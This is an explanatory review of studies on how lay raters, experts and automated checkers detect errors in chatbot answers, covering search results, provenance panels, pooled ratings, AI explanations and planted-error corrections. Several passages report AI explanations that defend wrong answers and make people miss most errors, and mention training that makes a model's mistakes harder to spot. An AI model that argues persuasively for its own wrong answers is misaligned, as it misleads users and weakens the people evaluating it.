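*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search results help people spot errors. In the study, 560 people in the United States each rated the accuracy of nine answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 had written the answers in August 2024. A third of the answers were genuine, a third had minor fabrications and a third had major ones. For a question about swallowing chewing gum, the minor fabrication was that the gum often blocks the intestines, and the major one was that it wraps itself around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

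One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

The difference in ratings between genuine answers and answers with minor fabrications roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when people were given search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Answers with minor fabrications still scored well above the middle of the scale.

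Only the people who searched for themselves gave genuine answers higher ratings. The researchers suggest that people discount evidence an AI system offers in its own favour. Uneven losses of participants may also have contributed, because those who stayed in the search group may have been more diligent. The team recruited 600 people, and if each group began with 200, the search group lost 23 while the others lost eight and nine.

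Seeing search results also lowered people's overall opinion of the model, from 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5. Two thirds of the answers were false, so a lower opinion was deserved, though the extra reading may also have annoyed people. A developer who judges a product by user satisfaction therefore has a reason not to help users check its answers.

These were good conditions for searching, because about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. Searching did little to help Yazan's participants, whose wrong answers came from misleading search results in the first place. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), reports that searching made false news stories seem truer. People judged those stories within about a day of publication, when there may have been little reliable coverage to find. Researchers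 who give raters search results should therefore check that the results contain the answer.

A second answer from the same model is an easier form of evidence to provide. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, and showed them one, two or three passages from GPT-3.5. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Two conflicting passages lowered people's opinion of the AI and improved their scores on questions about the content, after adjustment for other differences. With three passages, the conflict had no significant effect on those scores. Among people whose first guess differed from the majority of three conflicting passages, 71% switched to the majority answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. The experiment used a single question, and a second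 answer can't reveal an error the model makes every time.

### Links from a claim to its data

Readers given search results still have to find the relevant sentence. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, removed that work for claims about website traffic, such as the share of visitors who abandon a shopping basket. Their system attaches a panel to each number, showing the steps of the analysis that produced the number. If the claim doesn't match the analysis, the system marks the claim and the mismatch in red.

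In one experiment, 90 people rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four were wrong, including one that said the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the analysis gave 1,844. People who saw only the claims did slightly worse than chance, giving the wrong ones an average of 1.63 and the correct ones 1.11. People who saw the computer code behind the claims gave the wrong ones an average of 0.03 and the correct ones 2.40. People who saw the panel and red marks gave the wrong ones an average of −2.17 and the correct ones 2.79.

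This effect is far larger than that of search results, but the researchers placed the red marks themselves, and the marks were always right. The result shows that people believe a clear mark, as they believed the orange highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment. It doesn't show that people can find an error from the steps alone, because no group saw the panel without the marks. The participants also did work related to data analysis, so they weren't typical lay raters.

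An earlier experiment by Law and colleagues is a reason for caution. All ten claims in it were correct, and showing the code raised their average rating from 0.93 to 2.44. But 17 of the 30 people who saw the code had little or no programming experience, and some of them probably trusted the claims because code was shown rather than because they had followed it.

### Narrower questions

Everyone in those experiments rated one claim at a time. This helps even without added evidence, because a rater who spots one false detail in a long answer doesn't have to decide how much to mark down the whole answer. But it takes more judgements, ten for an answer with ten claims, and false alarms add up. If a rater wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, about 40% of entirely correct ten-claim answers will receive at least one flag. Claims and whole answers therefore need separate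 error rates.

Having some people judge accuracy and others judge overall quality should reduce the halo effect, the influence of a general impression on specific ratings. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) collected ratings of restaurant reviews and job profiles on five criteria, including coherence, writing style and overall quality. Workers earned $0.02 for rating one criterion per task or $0.05 for rating all five together, so collecting the five ratings separately cost twice as much.

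Ito and Kashima found that rating the criteria together affected the marks, and they built statistical models that partly remove the effect. Using these models may cost less than running separate tasks. Ito and Kashima treated separate ratings as the unbiased standard, but conceded that a general impression can still sway a rater who answers only one question. People had written all the texts they used, and factual accuracy was not among the criteria. If raters in Hosking's experiment gave lower marks for factual accuracy simply because a response was off topic, separating the questions would not have fixed the problem.

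Ranking answers, like voting for a preferred one, avoids the problem that some raters score more generously than others. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had crowd workers evaluate four models' summaries of 100 news articles from each of two collections. Some workers scored each summary, while others picked only the most and least consistent of the four, a method called best–worst scaling. In one version of this method, workers also used a three-point scale to rate how much those two differed.

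To measure reliability, the researchers split the ratings into two groups and calculated the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with size of difference | 0.92 | 0.93 |

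Ranking helped a lot for CNN/DailyMail, where most summaries were fairly accurate and workers gave many of them a 4 or 5. It made little difference for XSum, where the models differed more. Recent chatbots are more like the CNN/DailyMail case because their answers are usually correct. Ranking cost no more than the other methods, since workers earned $5 per block of 20 summaries under all of them. These correlations are rough, however, because they come from only four models.

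Agreement about individual summaries stayed low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.04 to 0.29 for CNN/DailyMail. When workers scored the same summaries again a week later, their scores changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale. So although these methods can rank systems fairly reliably, they provide little information about any one answer.

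Tang and colleagues measured reliability but not validity, and their workers judged whether a summary matched its article rather than whether it was true. Rankings also can't be used to estimate how many answers contain errors, because the best of four answers may still be wrong.

### Pooling many raters

Pooling weak individual judgements can produce a strong one, provided that researchers don't just follow the majority. Suppose 25 raters like rater A judge the same answer independently. On average, 7.5 of them will flag it if it is wrong and 2.5 if it is correct. A rule that treats an answer as wrong when at least five raters flag it would catch 91% of wrong answers and flag about 10% of correct ones. A majority rule would catch less than 2% of wrong answers, because at least 13 of the 25 raters would have to flag the same answer.

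This calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that 70% of raters flag each of the easiest third of errors, and only 10% flag each of the rest, the same percentage that wrongly flag a correct answer. The average hit rate is still 30%, but the five-flag rule now catches only about 40% of the errors, because pooling corrects raters' random mistakes but not the mistakes most of them share. The low average hit rates in the earlier experiments are compatible with either case, so they don't show how much pooling would help.

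The best evidence for pooling lay ratings comes from research on news. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) studied 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 crowd workers rated the articles from the headline and opening sentence or so. The average ratings of small, politically balanced crowds correlated with the fact-checkers' average ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. According to MIT News, the method costs about $0.90 per story.

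Fact-checkers also disagree with each other, so matching their level of agreement is a lower standard than being right. Still, the result is impressive for people who did no research. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on a series of crowdsourcing studies, likewise found that lay judgements of truthfulness often agree with experts'. The quality of the lay judgements depended partly on timing and on the workers' experience, and improved over time.

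Crowds are limited in what they can judge. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites work by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowd ratings of credibility were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts. A false political story may have a sensational headline or an obvious slant, which many readers can recognise, but an AI answer with a slightly wrong date has no such sign.

Ratings can also be biased when raters choose what to rate. Crowd fact-checking systems, such as X's Community Notes, let volunteers choose which claims to check, and *Trust the crowd* (2026) notes that volunteers more often check claims from people with opposing views. A research team can avoid this bias by drawing answers at random and assigning them to raters, instead of relying on users to flag answers.

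### Experts and automated checkers

Experts cost more than lay raters. For their study of online searches, Aslett and colleagues paid six professional fact-checkers $10 each per article, or $60 in total, compared with about $0.90 for the crowd method. Paying for several checkers is worthwhile because even careful checking can fail. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked chatbot conversations and found that some of the errors were "zombie statistics", discredited figures that still appear in reputable sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A checker who stops at the first reputable source would mark such a figure correct.

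A sensible compromise is to have experts check a random sample of answers and use cheaper methods for the rest. The experts' labels then make it possible to measure how good the cheaper methods are.

Automated checkers are the main alternative to lay raters. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, GPT-3.5 judged 200 claims that crowd workers had written to fool other people, half of them true. It judged 78% of the claims correctly with relevant Wikipedia passages and 59.5% without them. Those results date from the summer of 2023, so they reveal little about how well a checker built on a model from late 2026 would do. OpenAI's 2025 comparison, in which its grader did better than human checkers, is more informative.

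An automated checker's accuracy depends on both the model and the claims it checks, so no single figure applies to all checkers. Teams can measure a checker's H and F on their own material, as they would for a person. If the checker finds errors better than lay raters do, it makes sense to use it for correctness and to ask lay raters whether the answer is clear and useful.

### When an AI explains its verdict

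Many teams leave the decision to a person and have the AI explain its verdict. The experiment with GPT-3.5 tested this with 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. The table shows how often they judged claims correctly when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. People who saw passages, or arguments for and against the claim, did not see the AI's verdict.

| What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
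|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | not given |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People judged correctly 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% unaided. Explanations took less than half the time, but people did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Showing arguments for both sides prevented most of that harm but also lost much of the benefit. Showing the passages and explanation together took longer and did not significantly improve on either alone.

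People who saw explanations were also less accurate than the AI that wrote them, 74% compared with 78%. If the rates in the table stayed the same, a more accurate AI would widen this difference. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people with explanations would be right about 84% of the time and people with passages about 78%. Explanations would then be the better aid, but people would be more accurate if they adopted every AI verdict. The rates might change, though, because the claims that a more accurate AI got wrong would probably differ from those that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

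*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with 162 lay people. Each person checked 15 answers that an AI model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked the model for plausible errors. People checked the answers against the full article, three retrieved paragraphs or an AI explanation. The hit and false-alarm rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

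| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with explanations missed well over half the errors. Sensitivity (d′) was similar in all three groups, between 1.8 and 2.0. The explanations mainly made people more reluctant to call an answer wrong, and response bias (c) rose from about 0.35 with the full article to about 1.16 with explanations. This did not show clearly in overall accuracy because most of the answers were correct.

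The researchers told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes refused and explained why the answer was wrong. An AI asked for a neutral verdict would probably have misled people less, so the finding applies better to chatbots that defend their own answers than to independent checkers.

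Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how 308 people responded to answers from GPT-4o. The questions were deliberately hard, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered each one correctly. With no explanation or links to sources, participants rejected 22% of wrong answers and 33% of correct ones. Adding an explanation lowered these figures to 17% and 22%. Adding only links raised rejections of wrong answers to 32% and lowered rejections of correct ones to 27%. With both links and an explanation, the figures were 23% and 20%. Participants rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones only when they had links, and the difference was small.

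People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. For example, one explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, too, people who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Training a model can make this clue less useful, as it did in Wen's experiment.

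### Correcting an error rate with planted errors

Researchers who can't improve the ratings can still correct the error rate that the ratings suggest. They mix in answers that they know to be wrong and others that they know to be correct, without telling raters which they are. The flags on these known answers give estimates of H and F. If a share *e* of the ordinary answers is wrong, the share that raters flag will be

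flagged rate = eH + (1 − e)F

Solving for *e* gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If raters flag 12% of answers, H is 0.30 and F is 0.10, the estimated error rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10%. The 12% flag rate happens to be close to this estimate, but most of the flags are on correct answers.

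Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies the sampling error by five. With 1,000 independent ratings, the standard error is about one percentage point for the 12% and about five for the corrected figure, whose 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0% to 20%. Narrowing that interval to two points either side would take about 25,000 ratings, compared with about 860 answers for a checker who made no mistakes. About 3,000 ratings would be enough if raters did as well as the people who had the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Giving raters evidence that widens H − F therefore reduces the number of ratings needed, even when researchers plan to correct the result.

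These figures assume that H and F are known exactly, but small mistakes in F change the estimate a great deal when errors are rare. In the example, an F of 0.09 would give an estimate of 14%, and an F of 0.11 would give 5%. Measuring F on 200 correct answers would by itself add a standard error of nearly 10 points, compared with less than two for measuring H on 200 wrong answers. Researchers should therefore include many more known correct answers than planted errors.

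The correction underestimates the error rate if planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. Suppose raters wrongly flag 10% of correct answers, and catch 30% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. If they flag 12% of all answers, the correction estimates that 10% are wrong, but the true figure is 20%. Łajewska and colleagues expected their planted errors to be easier to spot than those in real conversations, and Yazan's results suggest that the errors left in better models are even harder to spot. An H measured on one model can therefore be wrong for the next.

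Comparisons between systems can also fail if raters respond differently to the systems' styles. Suppose a hesitant system and a confident one are each wrong 5% of the time, but raters flag 12% of the hesitant system's correct answers and 8% of the confident system's. With a hit rate of 0.30 for both, raters will flag 12.9% and 9.1% of all answers. Correcting both with an average F of 0.10 gives error rates of 14.5% and −4.5%. Researchers could tell from the negative rate that something was wrong, but a smaller difference in style would produce a false ranking that looked believable. They therefore need to estimate H and F separately for each system.

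In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 25 teachers to judge replies to questions from teachers in Sierra Leone, without telling them whether each reply came from a chatbot or a web search. The teachers thought that 10% of the chatbot's replies and 31% of the search results contained inaccurate information. If the teachers had the same H and F for both, the true difference would be at least the observed 21 points. But the search results often answered the question poorly, and the teachers may have marked them as inaccurate for that reason, as Hosking's raters did with off-topic responses. The 10% doesn't directly measure the chatbot's errors either, because teachers with a false-alarm rate of 10% would mark that share of replies as inaccurate even if none contained errors.

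Known answers also show which raters are good at finding errors. *Two Fault Lines* describes a proposal for crowd fact-checking that would weight people by demonstrated reliability rather than by how often they agree with others. That would avoid penalising the one rater in ten who knows that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. However, this weighting requires many known answers per rater, because someone who has seen only five planted errors may have caught two by luck.

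The best way to avoid unrealistic planted errors is to use errors the system actually made. Experts can check a random sample of the system's answers, and researchers can then calculate H and F from the lay ratings of that sample. This requires a large sample when errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, experts would have to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones. Their check would also measure the error rate directly, to within about one percentage point, so the lay ratings would be useful mainly for tracking later changes.
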